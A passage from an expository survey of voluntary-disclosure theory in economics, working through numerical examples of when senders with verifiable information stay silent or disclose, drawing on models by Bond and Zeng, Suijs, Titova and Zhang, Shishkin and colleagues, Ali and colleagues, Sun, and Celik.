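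Bond and Zeng stress that uncertainty about the audience does not produce silence by itself, because firms can still be ordered by their average payoff from disclosure and the classic unraveling argument still applies. Silence also requires firms to be risk-averse, and it arises precisely when it is safer than disclosure. In their equilibrium, firms with very high or very low variance stay silent while firms in between disclose. Investors correctly infer that a silent firm is at one of the extremes, and they pay a price based on the average of the two. An investor who likes variance and one who dislikes it therefore pay similar prices for a silent firm, though they would pay very different prices if they knew which extreme it was at.

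Let x be the firm's variance on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that half of investors pay x and half pay 1 − x. The firm is then equivalent to an applicant with two attributes, scored x and 1 − x, and no type scores higher than another on both. Every type has an index of 0.5 under the average weights, so a risk-neutral firm has no reason to prefer disclosure or silence.

If a firm's payoff is √p, where p is the price investors pay, its expected payoff from disclosing is ½(√x + √(1 − x)). This is 0.5 for a firm at either extreme and 0.707 for one in the middle. If the silent firms are spread evenly on either side of the middle and investors pay them 0.5, silence also gives a payoff of 0.707, so every firm can stay silent. The middle firms have a reason to disclose only if investors pay less than 0.5 for a silent firm. Risk-averse investors would, since they pay less for a firm they know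 less about.

Suppose for simplicity that investors take a fixed discount d from the price of any silent firm. A firm stays silent if

½(√x + √(1 − x)) ≤ √(0.5 − d)

which simplifies to x(1 − x) ≤ (0.5 − 2d)². With d = 0.05, firms below 0.2 or above 0.8 stay silent and those in between disclose. This reproduces the pattern that Bond and Zeng describe. With d = 0.1, only firms below 0.1 or above 0.9 stay silent, and at d = 0.25 even the most extreme firms gain nothing from silence.

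More firms therefore disclose when investors are more risk-averse, because investors then discount silent firms more, but fewer disclose when the firms themselves are more risk-averse. For example, if the firm values a payment at its cube root instead of its square root, the limits at d = 0.05 move from 0.2 and 0.8 to about 0.24 and 0.76. Bond and Zeng find both effects in their model.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in the example with the discount, because investors can assume that a silent firm has x = 0, which is worth at most 0.5 to any firm. The same reasoning applies to Bond and Zeng's setting if firms care only about the price, face the same mix of investors and have the same attitude to risk. Under those conditions, their explanation shows how silence can last once investors expect it from extreme firms, but not that investors must come to expect it.

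Bond and Zeng use the model to explain why some firms do not disclose earnings breakdowns, executive pay, or environmental and social performance, and why firms disclose less when regulators require any disclosure to be fully public. A firm knows more about whose tastes it has to satisfy when it speaks privately to one group of investors than when it speaks publicly.

*If Not Certain Be Vague*, which tests Bond and Zeng's theory on corporate climate questionnaires, reports silence at the extremes. This pattern does not by itself show that risk aversion is the cause, because *Voluntary disclosure of verifiable information with general preferences and information endowment uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2024) derives it from other assumptions. In that model, the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any information. If the sender's preferences respond less to the facts than the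 receiver's do, the sender discloses moderate news and withholds extreme news.

### A firm that does not know the investor's yardstick

Suijs (2001), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, had earlier studied senders who cannot predict the response to their news. His firms have only one attribute, the return on their project, and the investor always prefers a higher return. However, a firm does not know the standard by which the investor will judge it.

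Two firms compete for one investor's capital, which Suijs sets at 1. The investor can also put money into an outside option with a known return. Each firm's return is a fixed amount above or below a typical level for the industry. The investor knows this level but the firms do not. A firm may therefore know that it earns 8 per cent without knowing whether that is high or low for its industry. Managers' payoff U depends on how much capital they attract, and is either linear or concave.

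Suppose that the other firm stays silent and that returns in the industry are safely above the outside option. If a firm stays silent too, the investor gives each of them half of the capital. If it discloses, it gets everything if its return turns out to be the high one and nothing if it is the low one. Let q be the firm's own estimate of the probability that it is high. It stays silent if

U(½) ≥ q · U(1)

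For a square-root payoff, this means q is at most 0.707. As with A, the choice is between half for certain and a gamble on getting everything.

Silence is no longer safe for firms with lower returns. If such a firm is the high one, the industry as a whole is poor. The investor then gives the firm everything if it proves its return, and otherwise puts everything into the outside option. If the firm is the low one, the industry is good enough for it to get half by staying silent, but it gets nothing if it discloses. With a square-root payoff, disclosure is better once q, the probability that the firm is the high one, is above 0.414.

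In one of Suijs's numerical examples, q is 0.69, between the two limits, for every relevant return. There are infinitely many equilibria in which firms with modest returns above the outside option disclose them and firms with high returns stay silent, because the cutoff between the two groups can be any return above a certain level. The opposite pattern, in which only firms with high returns disclose, is impossible because silence would then be bad news, and firms below the cutoff would do better by disclosing too.

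How the typical level of returns varies across industries also matters. If it follows a normal distribution, a firm with a very high return can be almost sure that it is the high one in its industry, so it discloses and unraveling starts from the top. With a gamma, Pareto or Cauchy distribution, the probability q that a firm is the high one does not approach 1 as its return grows, so even the firms with the highest returns may stay silent.

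Suijs proves that full disclosure is always an equilibrium, but adds that the investor must be able to commit to skeptical beliefs. Suppose that one firm discloses and is low. The silent firm is then at least as good, so an investor with any doubt that it is low would put everything into it. As with A and B, skepticism deters silence only if it is complete. Without the commitment, full disclosure can fail if q is low enough. In Suijs's example, the limit on q for firms with returns well above the outside option works out at about 0.38. Those firms have a q of 0.69, so they would disclose even without the commitment.

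Risk-neutral managers can also stay silent in this model. If q is at most 1/3 for every return, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever discloses. The average-weights argument does not apply because the investor gives everything to the better prospect instead of paying each firm its expected quality. A firm that is unlikely to be the high one therefore has more to lose than to gain from a comparison.

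Disclosure in this model moves risk from the investor to the firms. When the two possible returns are close together, the investor loses little from not knowing which firm is which. Suijs gives an example in which everyone is better off if each firm may stay silent in return for paying the investor 6 per cent of the capital it receives. When the gap between the returns is twice as wide, everyone gains if the investor instead pays the firms to disclose. He concludes that mandatory disclosure is desirable only if the investor's risk is large compared with the firms'.

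*Voluntary disclosure of information when firms are uncertain of investor response* (Suijs 2007), the published version of the paper, reaches a different result. A single firm competes with a risk-free asset and a risky alternative for an investor's capital. In a partial disclosure equilibrium, the firm discloses average information and withholds both good and bad information. Bond and Zeng find the same pattern, but in Suijs's model the average firm discloses to draw capital away from the risk-free asset. Which types stay silent therefore depends on the receiver's other investment options as well as the sender's attitude to risk.

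### When risk aversion is a reasonable assumption

The insurance argument requires the sender's payoff to be concave, meaning that each further unit of payment adds less to it. This is plausible for an applicant whose income depends on one job, or for a start-up that must raise money from one investor to survive. It is less plausible for a sender who deals with many receivers.

Suppose a seller whose product has the scores of A sells to buyers with independent tastes, and its utility is the square root of the average payment per buyer. With one buyer, the seller can pool with B as long as Z makes up no more than 50 per cent of the silent group. The limit falls to 27 per cent with two buyers and 3 per cent with ten. With many buyers, good and bad responses largely cancel out, so the seller behaves almost as if it were risk-neutral. The responses don't cancel out if all buyers share the same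 unknown taste, for example because a whole market has turned against one kind of product.

A sender who can choose among receivers has even less reason to be silent. Suppose the applicant applies to two employers, whose tastes are again independent, and accepts the better offer. If A discloses, she gets 1 unless both employers want skill with clients, so disclosure is worth 0.75. If A and B both stay silent, each employer offers 0.5, which is worth 0.707 to her, so both now disclose. With a cube-root payoff, they would stay silent with two employers but disclose with three.

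Pooling fails altogether when the applicant's payoff is convex, meaning that each further unit of payment adds more than the last. If the applicant values a payment p at p², disclosure is worth 0.5 to A and B and 0.36 to C, while A and B each get only 0.25 if they pool by staying silent. The lopsided applicants, A and B, disclose because they prefer to gamble on the receiver's weights, and C becomes the worst-case type in a group without Z.

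For any convex payoff, every type gets exactly what it would get by disclosing. Whatever the employer's weights, the payoff from the average payment for a silent group is at most the average of the payoffs its members would get from their own payments. The members therefore get no more from silence than they would get on average by disclosing. Since no type accepts less than it would get by disclosing, none can get more. If the payoff is strictly convex, two types can stay silent together only if every kind of employer values them equally.

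Convex payoffs are fairly common. Shareholders of a firm close to bankruptcy keep the gains from a good response, while creditors bear much of the loss from a bad one. An executive with stock options gains as the share price rises above a set level but loses nothing more as it falls further below that level. The same firm may therefore be risk-averse when an owner with savings at stake decides what to disclose, and risk-seeking when a manager with options does.

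A concave payoff does not have to come from the sender's attitude to risk. It can come from the way the receiver responds. Gieczewski and Titova's example with two attributes works like this. A sender has high or low quality and one of two labels that say nothing about quality, and all four types are equally likely. The sender's payoff is simply the receiver's response:

√P(high) − 8(P(first label) − 0.5)²

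Because of the second term, any information about the label lowers the sender's payoff. If every type discloses everything, high-quality senders get −1 and low-quality senders get −2. If all are silent, everyone gets 0.707. If high-quality senders prove their quality and hide their label, they get 1, and this is the outcome that passes the test for joint announcements.

If the receiver can only approve or reject, the sender's payoff is neither concave nor convex, because it is flat on both sides of the required standard and jumps at the standard.

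## Pass-or-fail decisions and competing equilibria

Suppose the employer no longer chooses a payment. It hires an applicant if her expected score on the one skill it cares about reaches a bar, and otherwise turns her away. As before, half of employers care about technical skill and half about skill with clients. The applicant only wants the job. Since there are only two outcomes, her payoff is the probability of being hired, and her attitude to risk makes no difference.

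Suppose A and B are the only types, equally common, and the bar is 0.45. If A discloses, only employers who want technical skill hire her, so her chance of a job is 1/2. B's chance is the same if he discloses. If both stay silent, every employer expects a score of 0.5 and hires them, which doubles each applicant's chance. If the bar is 0.55, every employer turns silent applicants away, so A and B do better by disclosing.

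The change happens at a bar of 0.5. Each applicant's two scores add up to 1, so a silent applicant's two expected scores also add up to 1, whatever the employer believes about her. If the bar is 0.5 or lower, at least one expected score reaches it, so she passes with probability at least 1/2. If the bar is higher, at most one does, so she passes with probability at most 1/2.

| Bar | A and B stay silent | A or B discloses | C discloses |
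|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

C, who scores 0.6 on both skills, is certain to get a job at the two lower bars and has no chance at the highest. When the bar is above 0.6, a lopsided applicant has better odds than a balanced one, as with convex payoffs.

Applicants need to know roughly where the bar is. If A discloses, she gets the job whenever the employer wants technical skill, however high the bar. If she stays silent and pools with B, she gets it whenever the bar is 0.5 or lower. So silence is better only if the bar is more likely than not to be 0.5 or lower. If the bar is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, silence and disclosure both give her a 1/2 chance of getting the job.

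The silent group can also include some applicants with neither skill. If Z makes up a share z of the group, each expected score is (1 − z)/2, so at a bar of 0.45 the group still passes when Z makes up to 10 per cent of it. With square-root payoffs, every extra Z lowered the payment that A and B received, but here Z does not affect them until its share is large enough to make the group fail.

C gets the job at a bar of 0.45 whether she discloses or not, so she may also stay silent. If A, B and C are equally common, her silence raises the limit on Z from 10 to about 16 per cent. Her silence can also get everyone a job at a bar of 0.55. If she makes up at least half of the silent group, and A and B share the rest equally, both expected scores reach 0.55. *Hotelling Lectures*, a set of slides on evidence in games, identifies the best type's strict preference for revealing itself as the key to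 unraveling, and C has no such preference here.

A pass-or-fail decision can sustain a pool even if the sender knows the weights. Suppose every employer wants technical skill and the bar is 0.45. A gets the job if she discloses or if she and B both stay silent. B gains from silence and A is indifferent, so the pool lasts only if A chooses to stay silent. When neither applicant knows what the employer wants, both strictly prefer silence.

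### When the receiver has only a few responses

Pools that rest on indifference can arise even when senders differ on only one attribute. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) describe a seller whose product has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The buyer buys nothing if she expects a quality below 0.5, the product alone if she expects between 0.5 and 0.75, and the product with an add-on if she expects more. The seller can make any true statement about quality. He earns p from selling the product alone and 1 from selling it with the add-on.

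Suppose p is 0, so only the bundle earns him anything. If he always reveals the quality, he sells the bundle a quarter of the time. If he reveals only whether the quality is at least 0.5, the buyer expects a quality of 0.75 after good news and is just willing to buy the bundle, so he sells it half the time. A seller with a quality of 0.9 has no reason to prove it, because he sells the bundle anyway. In Milgrom's model he would prove it, because the buyer can buy any amount and would buy a little more. Shishkin and colleagues show that even Milgrom's seller may be able to withhold information if the buyer has to buy whole units.

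Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, give general conditions for a receiver with any finite number of responses. Their types can have any number of attributes, and the sender's payoff depends only on the response. Take any plan that assigns one response to each type. It is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it meets two conditions:

- every type gets at least as much as it would by proving what it is;
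- a receiver who knows only that the sender belongs to the group assigned to a response wants to give that response.

To carry out the plan, each type announces its group. It cannot announce another group, because that would be false. If the receiver gets an unexpected message, it assumes that the sender is whichever type would get the lowest response among those that could have sent it, so a sender who deviates gets no more than it would by proving its type. This skeptical inference, which leads sellers to disclose in Grossman's model, here keeps types in their pools.

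This result applies to the applicants if we treat the decisions of the two kinds of employer as a single response. Suppose that an applicant scores x on technical skill and 1 − x with clients, that every x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that the bar is 0.75. Under full disclosure, only applicants with x above 0.75 or below 0.25 can get a job, each with a chance of 1/2, so the average chance is 1/4. Now suppose that each applicant states only which of her skills is stronger. Her expected score on that skill is 0.75, so every employer who wants it hires her, and all applicants have a chance of 1/2. No applicant can do better by disclosing more, because a group's expected scores on the two skills add up to 1 and so cannot both reach the bar. Balanced applicants gain from being grouped with specialists, and the specialists lose nothing.

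Titova and Zhang also ask when a sender does as well without commitment as it would by committing to a disclosure rule before learning its type. For example, a prosecutor may want a judge to convict every defendant. Each defendant is guilty with a probability of 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With commitment, the prosecutor would send the same incriminating message for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants for whom he sent this message would be guilty, so the judge would convict them all, and the conviction rate would be 60 per cent. Without commitment, a prosecutor who knew that the defendant was innocent would send the message every time, and the judge would stop believing it. The judge would then convict only the guilty, as under full disclosure.

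The rule fails because it treats two identical cases differently. If the strength of cases varied continuously, the prosecutor could include some weak cases and leave out others. Titova and Zhang prove that when types vary continuously and the receiver has two responses, some equilibrium always gives the sender as much as commitment would. With a finite number of types, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly as much if each type is rare.

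With three or more responses, the best rule may be too demanding for some types. The table shows the seller's average profit for three values of p.

| Profit from the product alone (p) | Full disclosure | Best equilibrium | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.609 | 0.6125 |

When p is 0.5, the best rule is to sell the product alone if quality is between 5/16 and 11/16, the bundle if quality is above 11/16 or between 1/4 and 5/16, and nothing if quality is below 1/4. The average quality is exactly 0.5 in the middle group and 0.75 in the bundle group. No seller in the middle group has a quality above 0.75, so none of them could sell the bundle by proving their quality, and the rule is an equilibrium.

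When p is 0.6, the best rule extends the middle group to a quality of about 0.83. Sellers between 0.75 and 0.83 would break the rule by proving their quality, so the best equilibrium ends the middle group at 0.75. Shishkin and colleagues show that when there are three responses and higher qualities are at least as common as lower ones, commitment adds nothing if the top response is worth more than twice the middle one. The seller then cares mostly about the bundle and does not want to keep good products in the middle group.

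The bundle group pools high quality with fairly low quality. Bond and Zeng's silent firms are also at the extremes, but the seller here is risk-neutral, has one attribute and knows exactly what the buyer wants.

### Silence and disclosure in the same game

In another equilibrium, the same seller reveals everything that matters to the buyer. Shishkin and colleagues prove that this equilibrium gives him his lowest average profit, and that every average profit between the lowest and the highest arises in some equilibrium. When p is 0.5, his average profit can therefore be anything from 0.375 to 0.5625.

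Full disclosure is also an equilibrium for A and B at a bar of 0.45, supported by the same beliefs as with square-root payoffs. If employers believe a silent applicant is Z, they reject her. If Z is ruled out and they believe she is A, her chance of acceptance is 1/2 whether she discloses or stays silent.

Any employer belief that puts more than 55 per cent on one specialist has the same effect as certainty, because the expected score on the other skill falls below the bar of 0.45. With square-root payoffs, by contrast, any doubt made silence attractive. Full disclosure becomes more fragile as the bar falls. At a bar of 0.1, it requires employers to be more than 90 per cent sure which specialist is silent.

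The employer and the applicants prefer different equilibria. Suppose the employer's gain from hiring an applicant is the score it cares about minus 0.45. Its average gain per applicant is 0.275 if applicants disclose and 0.05 if they stay silent. An applicant's chance of a job is 1/2 if applicants disclose and 1 if they stay silent.

Better evidence can narrow the range of equilibria. In *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, Wu (2022) considers a firm that can offer a worker a job in finance, a job in accounting or nothing. Half of workers are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. The firm gains 1 from putting a skilled worker in the matching job and loses 2 from any other hire. Every worker values the finance job at 2, the accounting job at 1 and rejection at 0. Analysts and accountants both hold a degree that proves they are skilled but doesn't show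 in which field. They can also say which job they want, but the firm cannot check whether this reflects their skill.

Skilled workers can get any average payoff from 0 to 1 in this game. In these equilibria, two-thirds of those who ask for a job are suited to it. The firm is then indifferent between making them an offer and rejecting them, so it can make offers at whatever rate the equilibrium requires. Wu then gives accountants a certificate that proves their field. An accountant can now guarantee a payoff of 1, and every equilibrium in which skilled workers get less disappears. Analysts benefit too, although they have no new evidence.

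Wu also gives conditions under which full disclosure is the only equilibrium. The sender must be able to prove any true fact and always prefer a higher response, and each further increase in the response must add less to the receiver's payoff. The last condition relies on small increases in the response, which a yes-or-no decision doesn't allow.

### When disclosure gives everything away

Ali and colleagues find that silence and full disclosure can coexist for a different reason. Their theorem assumes a sender who favours uncertainty, a worst-case type for every message and types that vary continuously. The third assumption also requires payoffs to be smooth enough that a small change in the receiver's belief can break a tie between responses without changing the response much.

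A monopolist who sells to a buyer meets all three. Suppose that the buyer's value for the good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that production costs nothing. The game has at least three equilibria:

- All buyers stay silent. The monopolist charges 0.5 and half of them buy. Buyers gain 1/8 on average and the monopolist earns 1/4.
- All buyers prove their value. The monopolist charges each exactly that value, so buyers gain nothing and the monopolist earns 1/2.
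- Buyers with values above 0.5 prove only that much, buyers between 0.25 and 0.5 prove that they are in that range, and so on down. The monopolist charges the lowest value in each range and everyone buys. Buyers gain 1/6 and the monopolist earns 1/3.

In all three, the monopolist attributes an unexpected message to the worst-case type, the buyer with the highest value who could have sent it. This belief keeps buyers to the messages the monopolist expects, whether silence, full proof or something in between. It cannot break up a pool, because no buyer gains by proving her type. Ali and colleagues show that equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any division of the gains from trade in which buyers don't lose, the monopolist earns at least what a single price would bring, and the total is no more than all possible sales would create. In this example, buyers can gain anything from 0 to about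 1/4.

The same can happen without money. Ali and colleagues describe a proposer who wants a policy to be as high as possible and offers one to a player with a veto. If the status quo is 0 and the proposer knows that the veto player's ideal is 3, it offers 6. The veto player is equally unhappy with 0 and 6, so she gains nothing by revealing her ideal.

A prefers silence because half of employers want something she lacks, not because the employer would take her gains if it learned her skills. She still has a 1/2 chance of the job after disclosing. If she knew that the employer wanted technical skill, she could secure the job by proving hers, whereas a buyer gains nothing from proof, however much she knows about the monopolist. A and B also cannot be ranked by their skills the way the buyers can be ranked by value.

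The theorem does not cover the applicants as a group, because C does not favour uncertainty at a bar of 0.45 either. Ali and colleagues also show that their result can fail when there are only a few common types. If buyers have two possible values and the monopolist would normally charge the higher one, buyers gain nothing in any equilibrium. They would gain if some high-value buyers pooled with the low-value ones and got the lower price, but then, as in the prosecutor's case, all of them would join, and the monopolist would raise the price.

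### Which equilibrium to expect

Economists often try to narrow the range of equilibria by restricting what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. One such test bars the receiver from attributing the message to a type if some other type would strictly gain from sending it whenever the first was only just willing to. Shishkin and colleagues apply this test and another standard one to their model. Every equilibrium in which the seller announces a group and the buyer follows the recommendation passes both, so the tests rule out neither full disclosure nor the most extensive withholding.

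Gieczewski and Titova's test for joint announcements does distinguish full disclosure from the pool for A and B. At a bar of 0.45, full disclosure fails because jointly announcing, as before, that they are one of the two specialists raises each one's chance of a job from 1/2 to 1. The pool survives even if it includes a few applicants of type Z, because everyone in it is already certain of a job.

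If every member of the group must strictly gain, the argument against full disclosure fails for the seller with p equal to 0. Sellers with a quality above 0.75 already sell the bundle and gain nothing from an announcement. Those between 0.5 and 0.75 would gain, but their average quality is only 0.625, which is too low to sell the bundle. Good sellers do not need the weaker ones, but A and B need each other to get past employers who want the skill they lack. In this respect, the case for silence is stronger when types are unranked than when they are ranked.

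However, several equilibria can pass the test. Suppose there are three skills, a specialist in each, and employers who are equally likely to want any of the three. At a bar of 0.45, two specialists who pool have an expected score of 0.5 on two of the skills and a chance of 2/3, while the third discloses and has a chance of 1/3. Any two of the three specialists could form the pair, and the excluded one cannot offer either of them a better chance. Gieczewski and Titova also find that in general there may be no equilibrium that passes.

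Another objection to the test is that it assumes employers interpret an announcement as the applicants intend, although employers lose by doing so. An employer would rather treat "I am one of the two specialists" as a statement by A, but has no grounds to if B is equally likely to make it.

Another test, truth-leaning, adds a tiny reward for revealing the whole truth, so that an indifferent sender discloses fully. It keeps only the equilibria that survive as the reward shrinks to zero. Ali and colleagues apply it to the monopolist. A buyer priced out of the market gets nothing whether or not she reveals her value, so she would reveal it to collect the reward. This leaves only equilibria in which every buyer gets the good, but they still allow almost any division of the gains that gives the monopolist at least what a single price would bring.

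For the seller with p equal to 0, the reward restores full disclosure. Sellers with a quality above 0.75 prove it, and the rest of the pool is too weak to sell the bundle. A and B are unaffected at a bar of 0.45, since no tiny reward makes up for losing half their chance of a job. They would disclose only if employers already treated silence with suspicion. If disclosure is slightly inconvenient instead of rewarded, for example because it takes time, the indifferent senders, C and the high-quality sellers, would rather stay silent.

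What employers learn from experience may matter more than these tests. If every applicant discloses, employers never meet a silent one, so they cannot correct a mistaken belief about silence. Suppose instead that applicants occasionally forget to disclose. If A and B are the only types and forget equally often, employers who keep track find that silent applicants average 0.5 on each skill. Employers then start to hire silent applicants, which gives A and B a reason to stay silent on purpose. If Z is as common as A and B and forgets as often, the average is 1/3, employers keep rejecting silent applicants, and full disclosure survives. Pooling on silence is also fragile, because applicants with neither skill gain by applying and staying silent, and it collapses once they make up more than 10 per cent of the pool.

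Public rules can also determine which equilibrium occurs. Ali and colleagues discuss whether insurers should be able to base contracts on genetic tests that customers choose to disclose. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using the results. Customers might do better if they could prove that their result was one of several possible results than if they could disclose nothing. But they might also end up in the equilibrium where everyone has to reveal everything, in which case a ban would protect them. Ali and colleagues suggest that government agencies, intermediaries or insurers could steer the parties towards a better equilibrium, though insurers would have an interest in the outcome.

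Shishkin and colleagues draw the opposite lesson for buyers. Full disclosure is a possible equilibrium but not a guaranteed one, so requiring sellers to disclose can still make buyers much better off.

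## Disclosing some attributes or only an overall score

A sender with several attributes can disclose all of them, none of them, only some, or only an overall score. For example, Applicant A, who scores (1, 0), can prove her technical score and say nothing about her skill with clients, or prove that her two scores average 0.5 without revealing which is higher.

### Withholding one attribute

A risk-neutral applicant who has proved a technical score of 0.6 expects a payment of 0.6ω̄₁ + ω̄₂m₂, where m₂ is the client score employers expect her to have. Among applicants with the same technical score who don't disclose their client scores, the one with the highest raises m₂ by proving it, so the second attribute unravels as the number of apples did.

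This works because no employer prefers less skill with clients and because the payment is a sum, so the applicant can raise the second term without lowering the first. If the technical score is also hidden, raising one term can lower the other. When A and B are the only types and both stay silent, A can prove her technical score, but this also reveals that she has no skill with clients. If the average weight on each skill is 0.5, she gains 0.25 on the first term and loses 0.25 on the second.

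### A feature that buyers rank differently

The first condition fails when receivers disagree about whether more of an attribute is better. Sun (2011), in *Disclosing Multiple Product Attributes*, models a monopolist whose product has a quality v, which all buyers want to be high, and a feature l between 0 and 1, on which their tastes differ. For a magazine, l could be the share of text rather than pictures. Buyers' ideal values of l are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a buyer whose ideal is c values the product at v − |c − l|. The seller has no production costs and charges everyone the same price.

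Buyers at first know the quality but not the feature. Suppose the quality is 1 and the feature is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. If a seller at 0 discloses the feature, buyers value the product at anything from 1 down to 0, so the seller's best price is 0.5, half of them buy, and the profit is 0.25. If sellers at both 0 and 1 stay silent, every buyer expects a mismatch of 0.5. A buyer whose ideal is 0.2, for example, is 0.2 from one possible product and 0.8 from the other. Everyone then values the product at 0.5 and buys at that price, so the profit is 0.5.

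A seller with a quality of 0.5 earns more by disclosing than by staying silent. If he is silent, buyers who expect a mismatch of 0.5 would pay nothing, but if he discloses, he earns 0.0625 from the buyers closest to him. Silence becomes more profitable than disclosure once v − 0.5 exceeds v²/4, where v is quality, which happens at about v = 0.59.

When the feature can be anywhere from 0 to 1, sellers near the middle disclose and sellers near the ends stay silent. For evenly spread features, the table shows one of Sun's equilibria, in which all silent sellers charge v − 0.5 and every buyer accepts.

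| Known quality | Profit of a silent seller | Silent if this close to 0 or 1 | Share of sellers who are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | all but the exact middle |

Sellers with higher quality are less likely to disclose the feature. A low-quality seller can sell only to buyers who are sure of a good match. A high-quality seller wants to sell to the whole market at a high price, and disclosure would put off the buyers with the worst match. Sun proves that in the most profitable equilibrium that treats the two ends alike, the share of silent sellers never falls as quality rises. Full disclosure is also always an equilibrium, because buyers can assume that a silent seller is as far from the middle as possible.

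Sun compares this prediction with data on magazines, since a free trial reveals a magazine's style. Of the 100 best-selling magazines on Amazon in November 2006, 49 offered free trials. Thirteen of the 100 had recently won a major award for general excellence, and only four of those offered trials. The lower rate among award winners fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. If each magazine had a 49 per cent chance of offering a trial, four or fewer out of 13 would do so about 15 per cent of the time.

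### When the best seller stays silent

New products have no reputation, so Sun also considers buyers who know neither the quality nor the feature. In this case, the seller must disclose both or neither, as with a free sample that reveals everything. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1 or 0.8 and the feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If all sellers stay silent, buyers expect a quality of 0.9 and a mismatch of 0.5, so each seller charges 0.4 and sells to everyone. A seller with a quality of 1 would earn only 0.25 by disclosing, so even the highest-quality sellers stay silent.

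If the lower quality is 0.4 instead of 0.8, buyers pay only 0.2 for a silent seller's product, and the best sellers disclose. So the best sellers stay silent only if a feature is far from the middle and the other silent sellers are not much worse than they are.

When buyers don't know the quality, a higher-quality seller is more likely to disclose than a lower-quality one with the same feature, because staying silent forfeits the premium that high quality would earn. This reverses the result for known quality. Sun suggests that a high-quality seller may therefore disclose when a product is new and stop once it has a reputation, while a low-quality seller may do the opposite.

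Sun's model also applies to a product with several qualities if v stands for their average and l for how they are distributed. A health plan may be good at eye care and poor at child immunization, and families will disagree about how much that matters. An insurer whose uneven plan has a high average may then disclose nothing, while one whose balanced plan has a lower average discloses.

The best seller has less reason to stay silent if he can prove his quality without revealing the feature. In the example with qualities 1 and 0.8, buyers who still considered the two features equally likely would pay 0.5 for a product of proven quality 1 and 0.4 for a silent seller's product. Quality would then unravel while the feature stayed hidden. Celik (2011), in *Information Unraveling Revisited*, argues more generally that the seller fully reveals his quality in every equilibrium, because his revenue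 rises with the quality that buyers believe in.

The argument holds only if proving quality does not worsen buyers' beliefs about the feature. If buyers assumed that a seller who proved only his quality was at 0 on the feature, a seller with a quality of 1 would earn 0.25 and would rather disclose nothing.

### Revealing the distance but not the direction

In Celik's main model, the product has a known quality and a hidden feature, and the seller can make any true statement about the feature. A buyer whose ideal feature is λ values a product with feature x at v − t(λ − x)², where t measures how much a mismatch matters to her. The seller does not know λ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

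Suppose the seller announces that the feature is between 0.3 and 0.7. Buyers know that a product near the middle is easier to sell, so a seller whose feature is 0.4 would have announced a narrower range. They conclude that the feature is exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.7. The distance from the middle unravels, but buyers still don't know the direction. Celik compares this to a house advertised as within a certain distance of a central square, which buyers should assume is exactly that far away.

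Hiding the direction makes the product appeal to buyers on both sides, but buyers who cannot tell x from 1 − x each value it t(½ − x)² less than a product known to be in the middle. With v = 0.6 and t = 1, a seller at 0.3 earns about 0.323 if he reveals only the distance from the middle and 0.310 if he reveals the feature. A seller at 0.05 earns more by revealing the feature, because buyers would otherwise think it might be 0.95. In this example, sellers reveal the exact feature if it is between about 0.45 and 0.55 or within about 0.08 of either end, and the rest reveal only the distance.

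Sellers disclose more when buyers care more about a good match. If v/t is below about 0.52, every seller reveals the exact feature. If it is above 0.75, only a seller exactly in the middle does.

Forcing sellers to reveal the feature can hurt or help buyers. In one of Sun's examples, the quality is 1 and the feature is equally likely to be a or 1 − a. With a = 0.3, buyers gain 0.21 on average if the seller is silent and 0.12 if he must disclose, because disclosure raises his price from 0.5 to 0.65. With a = 0, they gain nothing if he is silent and 0.125 if he must disclose. In Celik's model, a mandate never raises the combined gains of buyer and seller, because a seller who hides the direction does so to sell to more buyers.

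### When full disclosure is possible, and when it is certain

Koessler and Renault (2012), in *When does a firm disclose product information?*, study a firm that chooses a price and what to disclose to a consumer whose tastes it does not know. They show that full disclosure is always an equilibrium if product and consumer types are independent, meaning that the firm cannot infer anything about the consumer's tastes from its own product.

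Independence matters because it makes a firm's payoff from being taken for another type the same whatever its true type, which rules out cycles. Consumers can then assume that a vague firm is the least profitable type its message allows. Without independence, sellers can form a cycle, as the pessimistic applicants did. For example, a seller at 0 may expect to meet mostly buyers who prefer 1, and a seller at 1 mostly buyers who prefer 0, so each wants to be taken for the other.

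With independent types, Koessler and Renault find that an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when every type earns at least its full-disclosure profit. Sun's silent sellers earn at least that much. Koessler and Renault also give a necessary and sufficient condition on consumers' valuations for full disclosure to be the only outcome, whatever the production costs and consumers' prior beliefs. The condition allows for products of different quality and for some features that consumers rank differently, so full disclosure can be the only outcome even when consumers disagree.

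### When a competitor reacts to the news

Even quality can remain hidden if a rival sets its price in response. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, consider two firms, A and B, at opposite ends of a line, with buyers spread evenly between them. Everyone knows the firms' locations, but only the firms know whether each product is high or low quality. Some buyers, called quality lovers, will pay more for each improvement in quality. The others, called quality satisficers, only need quality to be good enough. Quality lovers are more common near firm B.

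Suppose that travelling the whole length of the line costs a buyer 1, that high quality is worth 0.8 more than low quality to a lover, and that the share of lovers rises steadily from none next to A to everyone next to B. If buyers know that both products are of high quality, the firms differ only in location, so they compete hard, and each charges 1 and earns 0.5. If B proves its high quality while A stays silent, buyers expect A's quality to be average. A then charges about 1.18 and earns 0.56, while B charges about 1.32 and earns 0.69. A therefore prefers silence even if its quality is high, because B concentrates on the lovers and leaves the satisficers to A.

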